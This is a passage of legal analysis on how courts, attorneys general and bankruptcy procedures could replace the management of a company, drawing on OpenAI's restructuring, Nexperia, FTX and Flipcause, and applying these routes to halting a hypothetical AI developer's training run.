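OpenAI differs from most developers because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls its business. A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, so state attorneys general do so on the public's behalf. They can ask a court to order the directors to follow the charity's purpose, to recover assets the directors have diverted, or to remove directors for serious misconduct. The foundation is chartered in Delaware and based in California, so both states' attorneys general oversee it.

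They used that leverage when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. In return for their agreement not to oppose the plan, OpenAI made several commitments:

- The foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits.
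- A safety committee of the foundation can require the business to hold back a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow its release.
- OpenAI gives the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These commitments create a possible route to new management. If the foundation's directors abandoned its mission, an attorney general could ask a court to replace them. The new directors could then replace the board of the business, and the new board could dismiss Altman. The foundation's existing directors could also replace the business's board without a lawsuit if they wanted to stop a training run. If the old board refused to leave, the dispute would go to the Court of Chancery, which has a fast procedure for deciding who a company's lawful directors are.

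The commitments do not give either attorney general a right to a receiver. If OpenAI broke a commitment, a court would most naturally order the company to keep it. The safety committee's explicit power to halt a release does not clearly extend to halting training. Courts give directors a lot of room for honest judgment, so an attorney general would need evidence that the foundation's directors had ignored the danger or put profit first, not just that they had assessed the risk differently from other experts.

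An attorney general's case against a charity can also take years. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association in August 2020, accusing its leaders of spending its money on themselves. A judge rejected dissolution in 2022. In February 2024 a jury found that its longtime leader, Wayne LaPierre, had misused the group's money. That July the judge barred LaPierre, who had already resigned, from holding a paid position there for ten years, but refused to appoint an outside monitor.

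## How a Dutch court removed the head of the chipmaker Nexperia

On October 1, 2025, several directors of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, asked a court in Amsterdam to suspend the company's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. The court did so within hours. Nexperia was profitable, and nobody had proved that Zhang had done anything wrong.

Zhang founded Wingtech, the Chinese company that has owned Nexperia since 2019 through its Hong Kong subsidiary Yuching. According to the Dutch lawyer Hennis (2025), in *Nexperia*, Zhang controlled Wingtech with a 15 percent stake, and the Chinese state indirectly held another 30 percent. The other directors could hardly expect a shareholder that Zhang controlled to dismiss him, so they went to court.

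### The Dutch inquiry procedure

The Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, handles disputes about how companies are run. In an inquiry procedure, it can grant a request to investigate a company if there are "valid reasons to doubt" the company's policy and conduct. If the chamber finds mismanagement after the investigators report, it can dismiss directors and annul the company's decisions.

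That takes many months, so the chamber can impose immediate measures. *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's public summary of its ruling, describes these as temporary steps that the company's interests or the investigation require, such as suspending a director or transferring shares to an administrator. The chamber can also appoint a new director. It can do all this before ordering an investigation, if it already sees valid reasons for doubt.

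Only certain parties can start an inquiry, including shareholders with a large enough stake, trade unions with members at the company, and the company itself. The advocate general, a public lawyer attached to the Amsterdam court, can also petition in the public interest, but rarely does. Ordinary employees, customers and members of the public can't start one. At Nexperia, some of Zhang's fellow directors, including the chief legal officer, petitioned in the company's name.

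### From the petition to the investigation

The first of the directors' two main complaints was that Zhang had a conflict of interest. According to Hennis, the chamber provisionally found that he had made Nexperia order about €200 million of wafers (silicon discs that are cut into chips) from a Chinese company he controlled. Nexperia didn't need the wafers and couldn't use them. The chamber thought Zhang was trying to cover the other company's losses.

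The second complaint was about governance. The US had put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024, and on September 29, 2025, it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted company. Nexperia had promised the Dutch government a supervisory board with real power but had not set one up. Instead, Zhang had reduced the powers of European managers and moved to dismiss several of them.

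| Date | Event | Days after the petition |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The Dutch economy minister forbids Nexperia to move assets or dismiss executives without permission | −1 |
| October 1 | Directors petition the chamber, which suspends Zhang the same day | 0 |
| October 4 | China restricts exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants | 3 |
| October 7 | After a hearing, the chamber suspends Zhang for the length of the proceedings | 6 |
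| November 19 | The minister suspends his order | 49 |
| November 26 | Wingtech appeals to the Dutch Supreme Court | 56 |
| January 14, 2026 | The chamber hears arguments about an investigation | 105 |
| February 11 | The chamber orders the investigation and keeps its measures | 133 |
| November 11 | The chamber orders Wingtech to stop interfering | 406 |

Hennis notes that the chamber had never before granted immediate measures without hearing the other side. The chamber later explained that Nexperia's survival was in immediate danger and that it had wanted to "freeze" the situation until it could hold a proper hearing a few days later. It also ordered everyone involved to keep the case secret so that they could look for a solution quietly. Wingtech soon announced the result on the Chinese app WeChat, and the chamber lifted the secrecy order.

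The October 7 ruling brought in only two outsiders. Guido Dierick joined the board as a non-executive director with the deciding vote. Drimble's *Wingtech nodigt beheerders chipmaker Nexperia uit in China* reports that a lawyer, Arnold Croiset van Uchelen, took control of all the shares but one. Yuching still owns those shares, but it cannot use their votes to bring Zhang back. The chamber left Yuching one share so that it could attend shareholder meetings and receive information.

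Nexperia's finance chief, Stefan Tilger, became interim chief executive, and other senior managers kept their jobs. At least in Europe, the new leadership already had the passwords and knew the business, whereas an American receiver usually starts without either advantage.

In February the chamber confirmed that it had valid reasons to doubt how Nexperia was being run. It found that the company had handled a conflict of interest "without due care," and it saw signs that, as the American sanctions approached, Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues. It also cited the split between Nexperia's Chinese and other operations, which opened up after the chamber intervened. It concluded that the company needed calm and decisive management, so it kept Zhang suspended.

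The chamber said that such investigations often take more than six months and that the report is normally confidential. No outcome was public by early December 2026. The investigation was probably still running in November, because Wingtech was asking a Chinese court to have it called off.

### The minister's order and the court's measures

The Dutch minister Vincent Karremans intervened in Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had invoked before. It lets a minister order the owner of goods to keep them available for an emergency. For a year, his order required Nexperia to get permission before relocating parts of the company, dismissing executives or making certain other decisions, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). The order did not seize the company, although news reports often said the government had done so.

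Karremans could block decisions, but he did not replace anybody. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament, compares his role to a supervisor's. Karremans wrote that Zhang had been moving production equipment, money and knowledge to a foreign company of his own, and that Nexperia's European manufacturing would soon have disappeared. People close to the dispute told Bloomberg that Zhang planned to ship machines out of Germany and the UK and transfer patents to China (Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025)).

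The order therefore kept the assets in place while the court changed who was in charge. It may also have protected the directors who petitioned the next day, since Zhang could no longer dismiss them without the minister's permission. After Karremans suspended the order in November, Nexperia only had to keep him informed about transfers of equipment and knowledge between its sites. Zhang remained suspended because the court's measures did not depend on the order.

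The company, the ministry and the court all describe the two interventions as legally separate. The ministry says Zhang's conduct prompted both, but the minister acted to protect the public and the directors acted to protect the company. In practice, the two interventions were closely connected. The Dutch state joined the court case as an interested party, and Nexperia's broken promises to the government were among the grounds for suspending Zhang. According to Hennis, the chamber also counted the minister's order among the dangers that justified acting without a hearing. The court did say that the order "plays no role", but that statement concerns its ruling of February 2026.

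### Wingtech's case

Wingtech told the Supreme Court that the first ruling was an "extraordinary and historic" breach of due process, according to Wilkes in *Wingtech demands Dutch top court restore control over Nexperia*. It pointed out that the ministry's lawyers had endorsed the directors' 81-page petition in a letter to the chamber on October 1, almost as soon as it was filed. Wingtech inferred that the ministry had seen the documents beforehand, which would contradict Karremans's public statements.

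The timing suggests coordination. That would embarrass the minister, but the complaint about the wafers could still be true, and the judges still had to assess it themselves. The objection to the lack of a hearing before the first ruling is stronger. Hennis, who is not on Wingtech's side, also thought that ruling might violate the rights to a fair hearing and to property. The chamber's best defense is that it heard all the parties before it ruled again six days later.

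At the hearing in January, lawyers for Zhang and Wingtech portrayed him as a successful entrepreneur dealing with difficult geopolitics, and said the government had "blindsided" the company (The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*). American sanctions might have given a Chinese owner a legitimate reason to move work to China, but they would not explain why Nexperia should buy wafers it could not use.

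Wingtech also has reason to question whether the measures are temporary. They have no fixed end date, and by November 2026 Wingtech had been without its votes for more than a year on the basis of doubts rather than findings. The court-appointed officials were by then asking investors whether they might want a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Wingtech calls their plans "expropriation." The officials deny this and say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The appeal to the Supreme Court had not restored Wingtech's control, and on November 11 the chamber confirmed that the officials could explore long-term solutions.

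### Factories beyond the court's reach

Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and the UK and ships them to Asia, where workers cut them into chips, package them and test them. In Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, the head of the Chinese business says that about 70 percent of the company's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, before the dispute. Wilkes puts the plant's share of output at about half.

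China's export restrictions of October 4 therefore hit carmakers almost immediately. Honda and Volkswagen were among those that had to slow or pause production. Supplies began to recover in November, after China started granting exemptions. Karremans said that suspending his order would help the talks with China.

In October, Wingtech had said that any deal to restart exports must also include Zhang's return. The Dutch government (2025) answered that the court case had to remain free of government interference. A minister can't promise a court's decision to settle a trade dispute, though he can withdraw his own order.

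Nexperia's Chinese units did not accept the new leadership. In November 2025 Nexperia accused them of ignoring instructions, refusing to pay for wafers, taking the company seals (stamps that make documents binding in China), and telling customers to pay into unauthorized bank accounts. The head office stopped shipping wafers to China, citing the unpaid bills. Nexperia China replied that the Dutch side had deleted its employees' email accounts and cut off their access to computer systems, according to Just Auto.

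In its accounts, Nexperia treated five Chinese subsidiaries as lost from October 1, 2025, the day of the petition. It booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses for the year, though revenue fell only slightly, to $2.04 billion (Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026)). The head office has been adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, and the Chinese business has been finding its own wafer supply. The directors split the company, though they probably saved its European factories if Karremans was right about Zhang's plans.

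In May 2026 Wingtech disclosed that it had also sued three Nexperia companies and three Dutch executives personally in China, under a law against foreign sanctions (Orrick, *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action*, 2026). It is seeking 8 billion yuan, more than $1 billion (China Daily, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). In August a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia has sued Wingtech, Nexperia China and Zhang in the Netherlands for about $2 billion (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026).

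In its ruling of November 11, 2026, the chamber tried to stop the Chinese lawsuits from undoing its measures. It found that Wingtech was abusing the law, told it to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan within seven days, and barred it from obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech says the fine for most violations is €5 million each or per day, up to a total of €300 million. That cap is less than a third of what Nexperia wrote off for 2025, so Wingtech might decide that disobeying is worth the fines. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. Even if that is true, a Dutch court could try to collect the fines from Wingtech's assets in Europe.

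### Whether this could happen to an AI developer

The chamber could act in a day because insiders brought the case. They could document what Zhang had ordered, and they were ready to run the company without him. Senior managers at an AI developer would have the same advantages, and their evidence about a training run would be better than any outsider's. But they would have to be willing to sue their own chief executive. Under Dutch rules they would also need the authority to act for the company, which a safety researcher who resigned in protest would not have.

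Location would matter as much. If an American court replaced the management of a developer whose leaders, bank accounts and main data centers are in the United States, the developer would be in roughly the same position as Nexperia's European half. The Enterprise Chamber could not replace that management, because it only has power over Dutch companies. It could suspend the director of the developer's Dutch subsidiary, but the American parent company would go on training models.

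Even a Dutch developer might be safe from the chamber if its managers agreed with one another and ran the business carefully. The chamber's measures, like the Delaware court's power over solvent companies, exist to protect the company, not the public. But the chamber held Nexperia's broken commitments to the government against the company, so it might do the same to a developer that abandoned a safety commitment. The advocate general could bring a case even if all the insiders were loyal.

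No US court has quite the same power as the Dutch court. A federal judge appointed the receiver at American Tax Service just as quickly, but on evidence of consumer fraud. Delaware courts appoint custodians mostly to resolve deadlocks, and Nexperia had no deadlock because it had a single owner.

Section 225(c) of Delaware's corporation law lets the Court of Chancery remove a director, but only if a court has already convicted the director of a felony, or ruled that the director was disloyal to the company, in connection with the job. The Court of Chancery must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm. Zhang would have stayed in office during the earlier case. The Court of Chancery can freeze a company's major decisions more quickly when two groups both claim to be its lawful board, but nobody disputed that Zhang was a director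 of Nexperia.

In Delaware, the other directors would also have had trouble getting into court, because the majority of a board normally decides whether the company sues, and a director who owns no shares cannot sue on the company's behalf. If two directors of an American developer thought their chief executive was about to do something disastrous, they would have to persuade the rest of the board, a shareholder or an attorney general to sue.

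## Bankruptcy as a way to replace management: FTX and the rules behind it

Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, signed his powers over to John Ray, a lawyer who specializes in failed companies, before FTX filed for bankruptcy. No judge took part, though people often assume that a court removed Bankman-Fried. Slashdot's *Forbes Publishes Transcript of SBF's Planned Testimony*, for example, calls Ray the "court-appointed CEO." If Bankman-Fried had refused to sign, FTX's creditors would have needed one of the compulsory procedures in bankruptcy law, which are slower and harder to use.

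### How Bankman-Fried gave up control

Investors had valued FTX at $32 billion earlier in 2022. Bankman-Fried also owned 90 percent of Alameda Research, a hedge fund that was secretly using money from FTX's customers. On November 2 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda held large amounts of FTT, a token that FTX had created. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that the company would sell its FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw billions of dollars, and FTX ran short of money to pay them. Binance tentatively agreed to buy FTX and then backed out, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Empire Goes Bankrupt in Sudden Fall of Bankman-Fried* (2022).

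Nobody could vote Bankman-Fried out. He owned between 53 and 90 percent of the main company in each of FTX's four groups of businesses, and many of the companies had never held a board meeting, according to Ray (2022), in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*, a sworn statement he made six days after taking over. Senior colleagues therefore had to persuade Bankman-Fried to resign. They negotiated with him during the night of November 10 while he consulted several lawyers and his father, a Stanford law professor, and he agreed at about 4:30 a.m. on November 11. The document he signed made Ray chief executive and gave him all of management's powers, including those to appoint directors and file for bankruptcy.

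Ray's first official act was to authorize the bankruptcy filings, which named more than 130 companies. FTX's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, had recommended him. The original plan was for him to be chief restructuring officer, a specialist who handles a bankruptcy but does not usually replace the chief executive. In a later independent review, *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner*, Cleary (2024) could not establish who had changed the plan or why.

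Bankman-Fried soon wanted his company back. In testimony he drafted for Congress that December, he wrote that he regretted "giving in to pressure" from Sullivan & Cromwell, from the top lawyer at FTX's US business and from others. Less than ten minutes after signing, he said, he received a potential offer of billions of dollars in funding. investingLive's *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried says in draft of testimony prepared for congress* reports that he told his lawyers to cancel Ray's appointment, but Sullivan & Cromwell replied that it was too late. He also suggested that the firm wanted the fees from a large bankruptcy.

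*FTX'd*, by the law professors Lipson and Skeel (2024), takes some of this seriously. It argues that the firm's work for both FTX and Bankman-Fried before the collapse created potential conflicts of interest that the firm did not disclose. By the spring of 2024, the firm had billed more than $200 million for the bankruptcy. Cleary found no evidence that the firm acted improperly when Bankman-Fried signed the document, and noted that Bankman-Fried's personal lawyers had helped draft it and could explain its consequences to him.

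Much of the pressure on Bankman-Fried came from FTX being unable to pay its customers. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The head of an AI developer with plenty of cash would have much less reason to sign over control of the company overnight.

### What Ray found and did first

Axios' *FTX's new chief takes aim at former CEO Sam Bankman-Fried* explains that the managers who normally stay on in a bankruptcy know how the company works and where its money is. Ray had to find this out for himself. He had overseen what remained of the energy company Enron, but he swore that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls."

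FTX had no accounting department, no accurate list of its bank accounts and no complete list of its employees. Staff asked for payments in an online chat, and supervisors approved them with emojis. FTX had used company money to buy homes in the Bahamas for employees and advisers. Alameda had lent Bankman-Fried $1 billion. He often used messaging apps that automatically deleted his messages, and he encouraged employees to do the same. FTX used a shared email account without proper security to access the digital keys that controlled its cryptocurrency.

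Ray first told banks to freeze withdrawals and ignore instructions from Bankman-Fried, and he set up a process for approving payments under his supervision. His team moved about $740 million in cryptocurrency to offline storage, although somebody had transferred at least $372 million out without permission on the day of the filing. The main companies got five independent directors, including a former chief judge of the federal trial court in Delaware. Ray also hired investigators and cybersecurity specialists, and he told the public that Bankman-Fried no longer spoke for FTX.

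Ray did not dismiss the staff en masse. He believed that many employees, including some senior executives, had not known about the missing money, and he expected to need a large number of them for the foreseeable future.

Ray's team sold FTX's stake in Anthropic to help repay customers, because whoever manages a bankrupt company has to preserve and raise money for the people it owes. The manager of a bankrupt AI developer would have the same duty, even if that meant selling the weights of a dangerous model.

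### The dispute over an independent examiner

Although Ray was new, FTX was legally still a debtor in possession. On December 1, 2022, Andrew Vara, the Justice Department's US trustee in the case, asked the court to appoint an examiner. An examiner investigates a bankrupt company and publishes a report but does not run the company. A chapter 11 trustee does run it, but Vara would have had a weak case for one. The statute's main ground for appointing a trustee is misconduct by *current* management, and Ray had replaced the people who committed the fraud.

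Ray's side, a committee of FTX's creditors and the liquidators of its Bahamian subsidiary all opposed the request. They said an examiner would cost creditors money, repeat work Ray's investigators were already doing, and put the security of FTX's cryptocurrency at risk. Judge John Dorsey agreed. Section 1104(c) of the Bankruptcy Code provides for "such an investigation of the debtor as is appropriate," and he thought those words let him decide that no examiner was needed.

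The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed him on January 19, 2024. In *In re FTX Trading Ltd*, Judge Restrepo (2024) reasoned that the word "shall" in the statute requires the court to appoint an examiner if someone with a stake in the case or the US trustee asks for one and the company has more than $5 million in certain unsecured debts. The phrase "as is appropriate" lets the judge limit the investigation's subject, length and cost, but not refuse it. Restrepo added that an examiner would not simply repeat Ray's work, because an examiner must be independent and must publish the findings. Sullivan & Cromwell's earlier work for FTX made independence particularly important.

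Dorsey approved Cleary's appointment in March 2024, 16 months after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and told him mainly to summarize what others had investigated. In May Cleary recommended three further inquiries, including one into the law firm's work on Bankman-Fried's purchase of shares in the trading company Robinhood. In September he concluded that the firm had not ignored "red flags," according to The Block's *Examiner finds Sullivan & Cromwell didn't ignore 'red flags'* (2024). In the published version of their article, Lipson and Skeel complain that he addressed little of their evidence, and they blame the firm's resistance for leaving him a narrow task and little time. They are not neutral, since Lipson had argued in the appeal for appointing an examiner.

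If a large AI developer went bankrupt, the ruling would help a lender or the US trustee get a public investigation of its managers, possibly including how they had handled safety. The $5 million threshold excludes debts for goods, services and taxes, so unpaid cloud computing bills would not count toward it, but a large unsecured bank loan would. An examiner cannot stop a training run, but the examiner's report can lead to the appointment of a trustee who can. In April 2026, for example, a New York judge agreed to put a trustee in charge of a bankrupt law firm after an examiner's report (Lever, 2026, *Ch. 11 Trustee To Take Over NY Personal Injury Law Firm*).

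### Rival liquidators in the Bahamas

Bahamian authorities were also trying to take charge. On November 10, the day before Ray took over, the Bahamian securities regulator froze the assets of FTX Digital Markets, the subsidiary that employed some of FTX's executives and staff in the Bahamas. The Supreme Court of the Bahamas appointed a local lawyer, Brian Simms, as provisional liquidator, to protect the subsidiary's assets while the court decided whether to close it.

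Simms then asked a bankruptcy court in New York to recognize the Bahamian proceeding. Ray's lawyers wanted that request moved to Delaware, arguing that splitting the companies' cases between two bankruptcy courts "simply makes no sense." They also accused the Bahamian government of violating the automatic stay, according to ION Analytics' *New FTX CEO alleges ‘complete failure of corporate controls’*. The automatic stay stops most lawsuits and attempts to collect money from a company once its bankruptcy case begins. Bankman-Fried, who was still in the Bahamas, told a reporter that his next step was to "win a jurisdictional battle vs. Delaware."

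He didn't win it, and the two sides agreed in January 2023 to cooperate. But the dispute took up time that both were supposed to spend looking for missing assets. Under American bankruptcy law, the court claims authority over a company's property worldwide, but a foreign court can still appoint its own person to control a local subsidiary. An AI developer with a subsidiary and a data center abroad could end up with rival managers, especially if its old leaders preferred the foreign one.

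### Flipcause and the chapter 11 trustee

Bankman-Fried stepped aside, but if a bankrupt company's managers refuse to, a judge can order the appointment of a chapter 11 trustee to replace them under section 1104(a). The judge can do this for cause, such as fraud or gross mismanagement, or because it would serve creditors and owners. In Delaware's bankruptcy court, whoever requests a trustee needs clear and convincing evidence. The US trustee then picks the new manager, subject to the judge's approval.

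Flipcause, a company in Oakland, California, processed online donations for small nonprofits. On November 14, 2025, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ordered it to stop operating, saying it was not properly registered and was late in passing on donations (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Warns Fundraising Platform Flipcause to Immediately Stop Its Operations*, 2025). The state also demanded a full accounting. Flipcause appealed, claiming that the law on donation platforms did not apply to it.

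Stripe, Flipcause's only payment processor, cut the company off on December 4 and froze about $2.2 million. Oakland Voices' *Flipcause may be liquidated. Lawsuits could shape what's recovered* reports that Stripe froze the money after Flipcause's leaders signaled they would not obey the state's order. Flipcause filed for bankruptcy on December 19 with about $70,000 in cash, according to *Flipcause*, a report by the bankruptcy data service ElevenFlo. It owed more than $29 million to over 3,200 nonprofits.

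The managers had chosen to file, so they initially stayed in charge. At the first hearing, on December 22, the executive chairman, Emerson Ravyn, testified that donations made through the platform belonged to Flipcause, not to the nonprofits. He also acknowledged paying himself $3.28 million and his brother, a former chief executive, $270,125. Judge Thomas Horan questioned whether management should stay in control, according to Oakland Voices' *California's attorney general seeks trustee in Flipcause bankruptcy* (2026).

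On January 5, 2026, Bonta asked the court to appoint a trustee. Flipcause agreed to the appointment on January 13, two days before the scheduled hearing, and Horan ordered it that day, as Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt Fundraising Platform Flipcause Gets Trustee Takeover* (2026) reports. Horan approved Jeffrey Testa, a lawyer, as trustee on January 22, according to ElevenFlo. Testa had control 17 days after the state's motion and 34 days after the company filed for bankruptcy.

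It happened this quickly because Ravyn had supplied much of the evidence under oath and the company had little money left for a legal fight. By then there was little left to save. Testa sold the business in March for $400,000, although Ravyn had valued it at $15 million. The case became a liquidation in April.

The state's lawyer, Kim Kasreliovich, argued that Flipcause's refusal to obey the attorney general's order showed "a willingness to flout lawful orders for personal gain" and made its managers unfit to run the bankrupt company. Horan never had to rule on that argument because Flipcause gave in. If other judges accepted it, an AI developer that had defied an injunction before going bankrupt could lose its managers for that reason.

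Suppose instead that the imaginary developer Acme entered bankruptcy without having defied anyone, and its managers went on training a dangerous model. A judge would have trouble calling that gross mismanagement if the model was likely to make money for creditors. The alternative ground, the interests of creditors, shareholders and the estate, does not mention the public. A plaintiff could point out that the Bankruptcy Code's sponsors spoke in 1978 of balancing investors' needs against "the public health and safety of the people." But Restrepo quotes that remark to explain why Congress wanted independent investigations of large bankruptcies. A judge would probably need clearer words in the statute before removing managers who were good at making money.

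### Forcing a company into bankruptcy

Flipcause's own managers put it into bankruptcy, and Bonta could not have asked for a chapter 11 trustee until they did. If a company won't file, its creditors can try to force it into bankruptcy with an involuntary petition under section 303 of the Bankruptcy Code.

A company with 12 or more creditors can face such a petition only if at least three of them join it. Their unsecured claims must add up to a little over $21,000, a small sum for a large company. The harder requirement is that the claims must not depend on a future event, and there must be no genuine dispute about whether the company owes the money or how much. Someone suing the company for damages therefore usually doesn't qualify.

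The company has 21 days after receiving the court's summons to respond. If it contests the petition, the judge holds a trial on whether it is generally failing to pay its undisputed debts as they come due. In the meantime, unless the judge orders otherwise, the managers can keep running the business and spending its money almost as if nobody had filed the petition. An AI developer could keep training models throughout this period.

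When creditors petition to liquidate a company under chapter 7, they can ask the judge for an interim trustee, who takes possession of the company's property and can operate the business until the judge decides whether the bankruptcy should go ahead. The creditors must show that this is necessary to preserve the property or prevent losses, and the company can get its property back by posting a bond. In a chapter 11 case, creditors can instead request a trustee under section 1104, even before the judge makes that decision, if they can prove one of the section's grounds.

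Managers who lose the trial can usually still convert an involuntary liquidation into a chapter 11 reorganization, which lets them run the company again unless a judge appoints a trustee.

Creditors who file also risk having to pay the company's legal costs if the judge dismisses the petition. If they filed in bad faith, they may then owe damages for the harm they caused, plus punitive damages. News of a petition could make investors abandon a multibillion-dollar deal with a large AI developer, so few creditors would want to file a weak petition.

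### Whether creditors could do this to an AI developer

An involuntary petition against Acme would fail as long as it pays its bills. Acme is paying its landlord, its lenders and the cloud companies that rent it computers. If three small suppliers filed over unpaid invoices, Acme could pay them. Its losses would not matter, because the trial is about unpaid debts.

People who consider Acme dangerous could not buy up its debts in order to file a bankruptcy petition against it, because the bankruptcy rules disqualify anyone who acquired a claim for that purpose. They could offer to pay a supplier's legal costs, but they would still have to find debts that Acme was failing to pay.

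Borrowing could make Acme more vulnerable. Loan contracts often let the lender demand full repayment at once if the borrower breaks certain promises, and one of those promises could be to obey court orders. If lenders then demanded several billion dollars that Acme couldn't repay, they would have large unpaid claims. But Acme would probably dispute whether it had broken the contract, and a lender might prefer to renegotiate, since it usually wants its money back rather than a change in how the company trains its models.

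A loss of funding could have the same effect. FTX collapsed in about eight days, but it owed money to customers who could ask for it back at any moment. An AI developer gets much of its money by selling shares, and shareholders can't demand a refund. If investors stopped investing, Acme could keep going until its cash ran out, which might be long enough to finish the model. A cloud company that cut off Acme's computers, as Stripe cut off Flipcause's payments, would stop the training much sooner than any bankruptcy case could.

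Section 303 also lets creditors force a company into bankruptcy, even if it is paying its bills, when a receiver or similar official took charge of substantially all of its property within the previous 120 days. If a judge had put a receiver over Acme for defying an injunction, its creditors could therefore push it into bankruptcy even though it was solvent. A plaintiff who cared about safety might not welcome that, because the receiver would have been there to carry out the court's order, while a bankruptcy trustee would have to think first about paying creditors.

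### Why the government could still enforce safety laws

An AI developer that was losing a lawsuit might file for bankruptcy voluntarily to get the automatic stay. This works fairly well against private plaintiffs. When Flipcause filed, for example, a federal lawsuit by 29 plaintiffs halted.

The automatic stay, which pauses lawsuits against a bankrupt company, gives little protection against a government. Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code exempts lawsuits by which a government enforces its "police and regulatory power," meaning its power to protect public health, safety and welfare. A state can start or continue such a suit, win an injunction and enforce it while the company is bankrupt. If OpenAI filed for bankruptcy, Florida could still ask the judge in its lawsuit to stop the company from developing new models. The families suing over the shooting at Florida State University would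 have to wait, unless the bankruptcy judge let them continue. If the companies the NAACP is suing over xAI's turbines went bankrupt, that case would probably have to wait too, because the NAACP is a private group, even though it is enforcing a public health law.

A bankrupt company may argue that the government really wants its money. Judges look at the purpose of the case, and an order to pause a dangerous training run would clearly be about safety. But the exception doesn't give the government any new claims, so Florida would still have to persuade its judge that some existing law covers the training of an unreleased model.

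Bankruptcy does protect the company's money. The government can ask a court to set the amount of a civil penalty, but it has to seek payment through the bankruptcy case along with other creditors. A fine that doubles every day would put much less pressure on the company if nobody could collect it for a year. The stay generally protects only the company, so a judge could still threaten to jail a chief executive who kept the chips running.

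A trustee who replaced that chief executive would also have to obey safety laws, because federal law requires whoever manages a bankrupt company's property to follow the laws of the state where the property is located. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that a trustee could not abandon sites contaminated with toxic waste oil in violation of state laws protecting the public, even though cleaning them up would use money that creditors wanted. A trustee who ran out of money to guard a dangerous model's weights might face a similar restriction, but only if state law required developers to keep them secure.

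## How a company can delay or defeat an order in court

A developer facing a court order can ask a court to move the case, suspend the order or throw it out. If the timing is right, it can lawfully keep training while it asks.

### Moving the case

A company's first step is usually removal, which moves a case from state to federal court, because it has only 30 days after receiving the complaint to do this. It only has to file a notice, which halts the state case. Removal delayed Florida's suit against OpenAI for most of a summer, although the federal judge sent it back to state court. The penalty for removing a case without a reasonable basis is small. The company may have to pay the other side's legal fees for that part of the dispute.

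Removal helps a company much less once the state judge has issued an order. Under federal law, an existing injunction stays in force after removal until the federal judge changes it. If a Florida judge told the imaginary developer Acme to pause Model 7 and Acme removed the case the next morning, Acme would still have to pause the model. An emergency order issued without notice would also stay in force, but for no more than 14 days after removal. A plaintiff who expects removal therefore has reason to ask for an emergency order on the day it sues.

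A company normally can't appeal a decision to send a case back to state court. One exception covers companies that say they were acting for a federal officer, as a developer that trains models for the military might. Baltimore sued BP and other oil companies over climate change in 2018, and the companies used this exception to keep arguing about the proper court until 2023. Higher courts let the state case go ahead in the meantime. But in 2025 a federal appeals court in Virginia held that an appeal under this exception automatically keeps the case out of state court, so where that ruling applies, a developer might delay the state case by a year or more.

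The company can also argue that the court has no authority over it. Merely raising this objection delays an order by perhaps a few weeks, because a judge can consider it together with the request for an injunction. If the objection succeeds, the plaintiff has to start again in another state, with no order in force.

### Suspending the order during an appeal

A company can appeal a preliminary injunction at once, but usually not a temporary restraining order (TRO). In federal court, an appeal does not automatically suspend an injunction or an order appointing a receiver. A company that owes money under a judgment can generally postpone payment by posting a bond, but a bond does not entitle it to continue an activity the court has forbidden. To do that, it must ask for a stay, normally from the trial judge first and then from the appeals court.

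The test comes from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), in which a man from Cameroon asked the courts to suspend his deportation while he appealed. The US Supreme Court told judges to consider four things:

- whether the person asking has made a strong showing that the appeal will probably succeed;
- whether that person will suffer irreparable harm without a stay;
- whether a stay would substantially injure the other parties;
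- where the public interest lies.

The first two matter most. Even someone who would suffer irreparable harm has no right to a stay.

These are close to the questions a judge asks before granting an injunction, but now the company has to persuade the court. A trial judge who has just found that Acme probably broke the law is unlikely to think it will probably win on appeal. Acme's best argument is that the legal question is new, as nearly every question about AI training is. It could also fairly claim irreparable harm, since nobody could restore the lead over its rivals that it lost during the pause. The plaintiff would answer that a stay would let Acme finish Model 7, leaving nothing to pause. An appeals court might compromise by letting the training resume while forbidding Acme to release the model or copy its weights to another site.

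Before applying the *Nken* test, an appeals court may issue an administrative stay, which suspends the order briefly while the judges read the papers. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in 2024 that such a stay should last no longer than the court needs to decide intelligently whether to grant a stay pending appeal. In practice, it can last a day or several weeks. Trial judges sometimes grant a similar grace period, as Judge Chesney did when she gave Perplexity a week.

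A week's grace period makes little difference in most commercial disputes, but it decides the case if Model 7 needs six more days of training, because Acme can finish before the order takes effect. A plaintiff should ask the trial judge to refuse any grace period, or at least to make Acme keep its logs and leave the weights where they are.

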